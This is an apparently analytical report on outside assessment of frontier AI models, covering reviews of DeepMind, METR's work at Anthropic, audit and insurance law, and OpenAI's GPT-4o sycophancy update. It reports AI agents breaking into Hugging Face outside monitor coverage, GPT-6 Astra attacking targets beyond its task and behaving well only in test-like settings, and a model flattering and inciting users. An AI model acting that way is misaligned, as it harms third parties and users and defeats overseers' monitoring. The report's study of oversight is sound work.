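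The reviewers disputed the first part, which DeepMind had supported with the premise that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. They found no worked examples or formal analysis behind that premise, and they gave two counterexamples in which one mistake in a critical place caused severe harm without anyone having to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, an error in newly installed software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

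The Knight Capital example is the weaker of the two. DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the safety case, so the reviewers set their own minimum of $1 billion for financial losses. Knight Capital lost less than half that. The CrowdStrike failure exceeds the minimum, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. DeepMind could reply that it was concerned with deliberate harm, but its premise about human employees was not limited to deliberate harm.

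The reviewers also could not establish what DeepMind meant by "internal deployment". A model used by one research team poses a different risk from one available across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search and Android. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy the model or had written it as an exercise. They praised the company for publishing a clear argument and releasing its tests. Most of their paper consists of recommendations for later reviews, and it reports no change in how DeepMind used Gemini.

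Four person-months of reading were enough to find a weak premise in a leading developer's argument. But the reviewers could not tell from reading whether DeepMind had an analysis of hazards and their likelihood, which engineers in other industries would expect to come with a safety case. They had no access to such an analysis and could only record that it was missing from the published material.

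METR had far more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's unedited reasoning. The companies also supplied confidential evidence about how they controlled their agents. METR organised its findings by what harm the agents could do, why they might attempt it and whether anyone would stop them.

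Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a collection of METR's posts, says that each company received its own private report and had no editorial control over the public one. METR stated that, apart from what it flagged in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. As an outsider, METR could therefore ask four competitors the same questions over the same month, which no developer could have done from its own records.

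The report's practical effect is less clear, because it did not ensure that OpenAI was watching for the danger it studied. METR published it on 19 May 2026. Less than two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation that the company's reasoning monitors did not cover.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had access to a version of GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. The Next Web reported the results in September 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Astra attacked targets outside its task without being asked to in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

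In OpenAI's modified ExploitGym test, by contrast, Astra never went for the forbidden targets. The two tests used different tasks, so both results can be correct. Together they suggest that Astra had learned to behave well in situations resembling the incident without becoming more restrained in general. OpenAI's result alone could not have supported that conclusion, and this is probably the best example so far of an outside test changing the interpretation of an internal one. The outside result became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. Outside testers have also repeatedly found ways around the safeguards on developers' models.

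### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The most thorough outside assessment to date concerns the speed of progress at Anthropic. If AI systems make AI research much faster, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic covers this danger in its risk reports, and METR has disputed Anthropic's account before.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and its own earlier research had shown that people judge such things poorly. It objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all the research by itself.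 METR also found that Anthropic had wrongly counted one missing answer as a negative one.

Anthropic had shown METR a confidential supplement for that review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that the supplement included an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR recommended that Anthropic also report evidence that would reveal a change earlier than surveys do. Anthropic discussed leading indicators in its August report, though it may have planned to anyway.

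METR's next assessment went much further. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, with about 15 interviews. According to METR's summary, reproduced by the blogger Zvi, METR's staff also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers, spending on AI agents and forecasts for future models. METR worked most closely with the two Anthropic researchers it considered best informed about the subject. Anthropic turned down a few of METR's requests and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

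METR's main measurement uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the original index, and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

From this and its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR limited the claim to tasks with clear instructions and easily checked results, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

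The result also depends on the choice of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different reasonable choices, and the lowest would mean almost no acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It offered two possible reasons for the difference. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, making the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

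METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved the increase by expanding its training compute faster. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. This estimate is the least certain part of the assessment and rests partly on what staff told METR. They described AI mainly as an assistant to human researchers, with only early signs that it was doing important work alone.

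Staff estimates of their own productivity were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company as a whole would not necessarily be moving 12 times faster, because an engineer who writes code much faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

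METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic down in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power, and found no good evidence of any. However, its view had changed several times as it learned more, and it had little confidence in its conclusion. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so the main result did not simply confirm what they expected.

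### Comparing METR's figure with Anthropic's

Six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had given a lower figure. Zvi reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, and about 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. Anthropic and METR both appear to have estimated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, but from different sets of models.

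| Source | Date | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Risk Report* | August 2026 | Less than 2 | Leading indicators up to 15 July |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | 22 September | At least 1.5 | A minimum |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | October | About 1.7 | The index, without the newest unreleased models |
| METR | 5 November | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | The index, with the newest unreleased models |

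METR's estimate of 1.9 is consistent with the Opus card's "at least 1.5". The comparison with the Haiku card is more informative because both figures come from the same index. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes the gap to its inclusion of new models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express lists three such models, whose training finished between July and October.

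Anthropic's internal models make it hard to maintain that the company made a single jump with its Mythos models and otherwise kept to its old pace. As Zvi notes, someone who saw only the released models could argue this. Even skilled testers could not have settled the question through an interface, because the internal models were not available to test.

METR also lists reasons its figure might be wrong. The figure may overstate the acceleration, because the index favours tasks with checkable answers and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. It may instead understate the acceleration, because some of the growth rates METR saw had recently risen again and the index has at times lagged behind the real-world effects of new models.

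### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Whether Anthropic has doubled its pace matters because a doubling would meet one of the company's thresholds. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article bylined to Zinner and a bot, there are two ways to meet the threshold. Anthropic can have a model that could stand in for all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of improvement, so that one year brings the progress that would take two at the baseline rate.

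To decide whether the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic must compare it with the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. For a doubling to count, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues. The policy distinguishes this from a doubling of researchers' productivity, so the staff polls cannot settle whether it has happened.

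METR's estimate is close to the threshold of 2, but its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the threshold has been reached. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then by a simple calculation it accounts for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, enough by itself to raise the rate to 1.7 times the old one. That would satisfy the condition about automation, which requires only that AI account for a substantial part of the increase. The baseline is more of a problem, because if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, a comparison with its fastest sustained period would give a smaller ratio.

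METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, covers the situation as of 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low at that date, but disagreed with how the company had described the acceleration. Anthropic had written in the public version of the August report that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

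Anthropic's statement was true of 1.97, but it would also have been true of 1.1, so few readers would have guessed how close the company was to its own limit. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration and that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements, so both views rest mostly on judgement. For the later period, Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, read her colleagues' report and thought the threshold had already been crossed.

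### How Anthropic replied

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He did not dispute the estimate of 1.9. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

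Anthropic changed its official position five days later, in the prospectus for its planned public share sale. Zinner compares three versions of the document. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

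The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about the company's overall progress.

The dates do not establish that METR prompted the change. Three days before METR published, Anthropic had warned that it might soon meet the threshold. But by then METR had finished its work at the company and had shared data and held discussions with its researchers for weeks. McCandlish says Anthropic began the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to accelerate, so both organisations may have been moving towards the same conclusion.

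The promised report had not appeared by 12 November. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom, and the latest dated entry on its policy page was still the August *Risk Report*. In the prospectus, Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but they were among the evidence it could not share because of the redactions. The public therefore knows that Anthropic expects to double its pace but has little of the evidence behind the forecast.

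It makes sense for a threshold to be met when a company expects progress to speed up. Waiting for benchmark scores to prove it would mean acting too late, because the research behind those scores would already be over. But an expectation is much harder for an outsider to test than a measurement, so access to the company's forecasts becomes more important.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. According to Zinner, the policy calls for the company to record critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. Anthropic also plans more demanding security research and systematic assessments of whether its models behave as intended. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

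### How often outsiders miss what insiders find

These cases show that outsiders can find errors and omissions in developers' work, but not how often outsiders miss something that a developer's own staff have found. A published assessment lists what the assessors noticed, so the public will learn of a danger they overlooked only if the company found it separately and chose to disclose it.

To measure the miss rate, an inside team and an outside team would have to test the same model without seeing each other's results, then compare their lists. Suppose the insiders found 20 serious problems, and the outsiders found 5 of those and 3 others. The outsiders would have missed 15 of the insiders' 20 problems, and the insiders would have missed 3 of the outsiders' 8. OpenAI and Anthropic came fairly close to such an experiment in 2025, but neither published a list of known problems that could be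 used to score the other.

During its assessment at Anthropic, METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, even though it had months of access and help from well-informed staff. If the assessment had ended a few weeks earlier, METR might have published a different conclusion about the bottlenecks. Anthropic also refused some of METR's requests, and METR cannot know what it would have learned from them.

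The record is also narrow. METR carried out many of the published assessments that involved confidential information, so the evidence is a better guide to one skilled organisation's work than to outside assessors in general. The record also covers only companies that agreed to take part, and a developer that expected an embarrassing result could have declined and so be missing from it.

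## The case for assessment required by law or backed by insurers

A law could require developers to have their models assessed. Most people who want such a law also want to change who picks the assessor, because an assessor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to keep that developer happy.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) compares the present market for AI assessment with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another. The agencies gave top grades to securities built on risky mortgages, investors relied on those grades, and the securities collapsed along with the housing market. The US government had officially recognized the agencies,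 but that did not prevent the failure.

There are three main proposals. A public body could test models itself, the state could license private assessors, or the law could make developers buy liability insurance.

### Testing by a public body

In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that the US government examine each covered developer from the outset. Officials would test the models and inspect the company's safety practices. They would check that the developer follows its safety framework and that the framework is adequate, since a company can fully comply with a weak one. Private assessors could add to this work later, but only the government could impose binding consequences.

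The developer would have no say in who assesses its models. Taxpayers would normally pay for the assessment, though a government can charge the industry instead. Since 1992, drug companies in the United States have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products, and the agency still decides whether to approve them.

A public body can also build tests from classified material. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that private firms find this difficult to do on a large scale and cannot use the most sensitive material at all. They add that people tend to overestimate how often this limit matters. Many tests of biological risk need no security clearance because they measure harmless skills, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure.

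If a public body wrongly clears a model, its leaders may lose their jobs, but the body loses no money and other people bear the harm. Officials who fear blame may be too strict, because the public notices a disaster that follows an approval more readily than the benefits lost when a product is delayed. They may also be too lenient if their government wants to win a technological race.

The main weakness of this approach is limited capacity. Thurnherr and colleagues describe public development of tests as expensive and warn that bureaucratic inertia can slow the growth of expertise in a new field. Britain's experience is more encouraging. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written by the UK's AISI before February 2025, says the institute had built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023. But the institute thought the science was too young for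 an independent evaluation to certify that a model was safe.

### Licensed private verifiers

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a licensed private body that checks AI systems against set criteria. Under one proposal, the state decides what outcomes it wants and licenses several IVOs, and developers hire one of them. The Institute for Law & AI's essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* attributes one version of this proposal to the scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and another to Dean Ball, who calls it "private governance". The nonprofit Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation.

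Supporters of private verification argue that legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies do, and that rules fixed in advance soon go out of date. They say private verifiers would work closer to the technology and could change their methods without waiting for a new law. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a market of expert-led organisations in which competition is supposed to improve the methods.

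However, the developer usually chooses and pays the verifier, and may prefer a quick, favourable report to a thorough one. LawAI considers this the key flaw in the verification model. The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse, because a verifier that loses one client may lose much of its income. Banning fees that depend on the result would not remove the problem, since a developer could pay in full for a critical report and hire a different verifier the next year.

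A verifier that misjudges a model could lose its licence and reputation, but it might not have to compensate the people the model harms. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would have given verifiers immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. A careless verifier would therefore have lost much less than the people harmed by the model.

Kalkar and colleagues, who are all affiliated with an evaluation foundation and so have an interest in this market, propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and that an independent administrator, rather than the developer, choose and pay the verifier for each assessment. They model the fee on the one charged by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies and is funded by those companies. Verifiers could not sell advice to the developers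 they assess, and staff who own shares in a developer would have to recuse themselves.

The proposal also covers disagreements between developers and verifiers. The verifier would record its questions and methods before testing began, and a neutral authority would settle disputes over access. A reserve in the fund would pay for a second team to repeat contested work, and neither the developers nor the first verifier could veto this. A verifier could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass an assessment by withholding documents.

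### Compulsory insurance

LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would examine the model and its safeguards before setting a premium, and if it set the premium too low, it would pay the claims from its own capital. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, and insurers also compete for clients. But an insurer that overlooked a danger to win a client would have to pay the resulting claims, while a licensed verifier would not.

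An insurer could offer a lower premium for better monitoring, or refuse to cover a model. If the law prohibited release without insurance, a model that every insurer refused to cover would stay off the market without any decision by an official. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), LawAI argued that liability rises automatically with the risk. A regulator, by contrast, would have to notice each new danger and write a rule for it. Liability also leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which are often best placed to find cheap and effective ones.

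The main weakness is that insurers normally set prices using records of past losses, and they have few such records for AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurers adding AI exclusions to their policies and lacking data on how often losses occur and how large they are.

Rare catastrophes are even harder to price. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion, and one insurer puts its chance at 1 in 1,000 a year while another puts it at 1 in 10,000. To cover the expected loss, the first must charge $10 million a year and the second only $1 million. Ten years without a disaster would barely help to show which insurer was right, because the chance of that is 99% on the first estimate and 99.9% on the second. Meanwhile, the more optimistic insurer would win the business, so competition could favour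 lenient assessors here too.

Insurers also limit their payouts. One that covers the first $1 billion of a loss pays the same whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $200 billion, so it has a strong reason to make disasters less likely but little reason to make the worst ones smaller. The same is true of a developer that would go bankrupt in either case. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, an undated memo, lists this among the problems that insurance cannot solve, along with correlated losses. If one flaw in a model harms thousands of customers on the same day, the insurer cannot balance those claims against years with few claims. The memo still concludes that insurance improves incentives for developers with little capital.

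CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents to supply the missing figures. It also proposes public support for losses too large for private insurers, following the example of the Price-Anderson Act, under which American nuclear operators buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents up to a legal limit. Such support might persuade insurers to offer cover, but it would also weaken their incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

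Another proposal, published on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make each frontier developer pay part of the cost of catastrophes caused by the others. Developers would then have a reason to monitor one another, and might form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done. Its members would understand the technology far better than an ordinary insurer does, but they would have to show their models to competitors, and they might all prefer lenient standards.

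Insurance and licensed verification could also work together. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification would allow insurers to enter the market. An insurer could choose and pay the verifier itself, so the verifier would have to satisfy the company that pays for mistakes.

### What the law requires

No American law passed by October 2026 requires developers to obtain an outside assessment before releasing a model. Some create duties that start later, and others only offer an option.

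| Measure | Status | Must developers obtain an outside assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025, voluntary to sign | Signatories must, with two exceptions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from 2028 | Yes, once a year |
| California SB 813 | Law | No |
| California AB 1405 | Law, registration from 2029 | No, but auditors must register |
| Connecticut pilot | Law | No |
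| FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Very large developers would, every six months |
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | No legal duty |

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their systemic (large-scale) risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. A developer that signs it promises to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for these risks, in addition to running its own tests. It may skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It may also skip it if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

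The first exception allows the kind of comparison that Anthropic made for Claude Opus 5.5 and carries the same risk of inheriting mistakes. The second reflects a shortage of evaluators, but it lets a developer proceed without an evaluator. Developers also choose their own evaluators. The European Commission has stronger powers under the Act from August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine a developer that refuses.

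Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, applies the requirement to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor may see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking.

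The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any important departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish the report within 30 days but may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The copy that the state attorney general receives is also redacted.

The audit mainly concerns procedures. The law requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the auditor checks that it has done so. The audit provisions do not require the auditor to test a model, approve a release or decide whether the developer's thresholds are strict enough. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the audit rule covers, and later ones cost up to $3 million each. The law also covers only catastrophic risks, such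 as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Kalkar and colleagues object that this emphasis neglects more common harms.

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). By 2028, a state agency must set the criteria for designating verifiers, but developers do not have to hire one. Those that do may pay the verifier at market rates. An earlier version of the bill would have protected developers who met a verifier's standards from some lawsuits. Under the final version, a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence, but the audit does not decide the case.

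The companion law, AB 1405, places duties on auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the state. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must avoid relationships that would impair their independence and cannot seek a job with a company while auditing it.

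Connecticut's pilot, passed in May 2026, is also voluntary. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers, and companies that pass a verifier's checks can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Developers therefore have a reason to take part only if they expect lawsuits and think the result would help them.

The federal FRONTIER Act would go further, requiring the largest developers to undergo an assessment by a licensed verifier every six months. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, so a long violation would cost far more than under the Illinois law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House of Representatives referred the bill to committee on 23 July 2026, and in October Kalkar and colleagues still listed its status as introduced.

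The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. But it would override state laws that impose new duties on developers in areas including auditing, so it could displace the Illinois audits before or soon after they begin.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no fine. Kalkar and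 colleagues see the accord as endorsing the present system, in which developers choose and pay their own assessors.

### The government testing institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models by agreement with the developers. In August 2024, the American body, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The British institute had similar access to several models, and the two bodies began testing some of them together.

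The American and British AI safety institutes have published some of their findings, including joint reports in late 2024 on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both reports came out after the developer had released the model. The British institute said in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it would publish selected results but leave out proprietary, sensitive or national-security information.

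The developer decides whether to release a model, and neither institute can stop a release on its own authority. They can warn the developer of a danger, inform their governments and publish what they are free to publish. The British tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, became public weeks after OpenAI began to release the model. The FRONTIER Act would expand CAISI's role by asking it to develop evaluation standards, but the Secretary of Commerce would hold the power to suspend a model.

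### Objections and replies

Critics argue that legally required assessment would be too slow for an industry that releases models weeks apart. The British institute estimated that automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. Tests with more manual work take another one to two weeks, and the deepest tests, with expert red teaming and sometimes human trials, can take several weeks. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, which would have been enough for the automated tests and perhaps for those with more manual work.

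Supporters reply that few models need the full set of tests. The institute starts with automated tests and moves to more demanding ones only if the results are worrying. An annual audit of a company's procedures also doesn't have to be repeated for each release. For dangers the rules don't yet cover, ARI would give the government emergency powers and let the courts review their use promptly. These are good answers for routine releases. But a model with a large jump in ability would still need weeks of testing, and delaying a model like that hurts the developer most.

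The shortage of experts affects all three proposals, since insurers would need them too. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors, and warn that people with the same training and friends may overlook the same dangers. One reply is that demand for experts has to come before the supply. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date in Illinois gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise.

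Kalkar and colleagues would use part of their common fund for training and introduce certificates for evaluators. They also suggest hiding test cases among assessors' ordinary work, a method adapted from the proficiency tests that forensic laboratories use. But if the duty takes effect before there are enough competent assessors, the audits may turn into checklists.

Capture, the tendency of an overseer to serve the industry it oversees, can begin with the choice of standards, before any assessor starts work. California's SB 813 requires the working groups that advise on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies. Developers know things that rule-makers need to know, and SB 813 also requires the groups to include safety experts. Kalkar and colleagues also cite a draft bill from Anthropic that would limit government action to cases of "imminent catastrophic risk". A common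 fund would help with the choice of assessor, but it could not correct weak criteria.

Finally, a public body depends on politicians who may want it to reach a particular conclusion. A new government can also reverse its predecessor's policy, as happened when President Biden's executive order on AI was rescinded (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). ARI proposes that safety standards should never fall below a level already set, although a legislature could repeal that rule too. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a body outside government could license verifiers, as a nonprofit accredits engineering degrees in the United States. A president who wanted a model released quickly would have less influence over such a body, but voters would also find it harder to correct if it failed.

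## Whether developers' assessments lean towards release

Laws that require outside assessment are worthwhile only if developers' own assessments are wrong often enough, and mostly in favour of release. The conflict of interest is a reason to expect this pattern, but doesn't show that it exists. An invented example helps show what to look for.

### How honest staff can release too much

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The developer's test catches 60% of dangerous models and clears 95% of safe ones. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The test would clear 40 of the dangerous models and 855 of the safe ones. So 40 of the 895 cleared models would be dangerous, and being cleared lowers a model's chance of being dangerous from 10% to about 4.5%.

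If the team instead put less effort into elicitation and the test caught only 30% of dangerous models, it would clear 70 of the 100, and a model that passed would have about a 7.6% chance of being dangerous. The team would honestly report a pass in either case, but the pass from the weaker test would be weaker evidence of safety.

The decision also depends on what the developer stands to gain and lose. Suppose the developer gains 1 unit from a release and a dangerous model does 50 units of harm. A developer that had to bear all the harm should release only if the chance of danger was below 2%, because 2% of 50 is 1. It would hold this model back even after a pass on the better test. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm can lose only 5 units, so in its own interest it should release at any chance below 20%. It would release this model after a pass on either test, or without testing it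 at all. It would hold the model back only after a failed test, since a model that failed the better test would have a 57% chance of being dangerous.

A company's interest can therefore affect how hard staff look for danger during testing and whose losses managers consider when deciding whether to release a model. Better elicitation would improve the test, but managers could still ignore harm to people outside the company.

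A release at a 4.5% chance of danger doesn't prove that the developer was biased, because users also gain from the model. If it is worth another 2 to them, society gains 3 in total and should accept a chance of danger of up to 6%. Society should then favour release after a pass on the better test but not after a pass on the weaker one. If users gained enough more, it should favour release after a pass on either test. Nobody knows these numbers for a real model, so outsiders can seldom show that a release was too risky, but they can look at how the company reached its decision.

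A bad release decision may come from honest error, haste or the company's interest. A company that makes only honest errors should sometimes delay a safe model as well as release an unsafe one. If haste is the cause, more time should fix the problem. If the company's interest is the cause, staff will question worrying results more than reassuring ones, however much time they have. The causes can overlap, because a company that profits from an early launch also sets the deadline.

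### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has said that it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 despite its own testers' doubts. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the results of automated tests before the update's launch generally looked good. So did those of an A/B test, which measured how a small number of users responded to the new version. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The release process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and researchers were studying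 related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI launched the update because users liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

Error explains much of this. The testers' complaint was vague, and OpenAI lacked the one test that could have made it precise. OpenAI does not cite haste as a cause. Commercial interest is harder to rule out, because the evidence that outweighed the testers' complaint was user approval, which also indicates how well a product will sell. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it believes this helped to cause the sycophancy. The A/B test then measured the same kind of approval, so it was a poor way to detect that the model had learned to please users.

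OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night after the launch and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It also promised that problems such as deception and unreliability could block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts) more to track progress than to stop a release. The quick reversal suggests that OpenAI misread its evidence rather than knowingly accepted the danger.

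OpenAI could investigate whether commercial interest influenced its approval of the update by giving the launch file, with the outcome removed, to reviewers from the product team and to reviewers with no stake in the product. If both groups approved the update, the evidence was misleading, but if only the product team did, interest would be the better explanation. In a suit filed in June 2026, the Florida Attorney General alleges a much broader pattern, that OpenAI put speed to market ahead of users' safety and disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

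### Less time for testing

In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of the original GPT-4o into about a week and had planned the launch party before staff knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

A *Financial Times* investigation in April 2025 found that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but less than a week for some newer models, and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". The *Financial Times* spoke to eight people familiar with the matter and found that testing had become less thorough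 and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). All three articles relay the same investigation, so they don't corroborate one another. Eight sources is a substantial number, but worried staff are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist.

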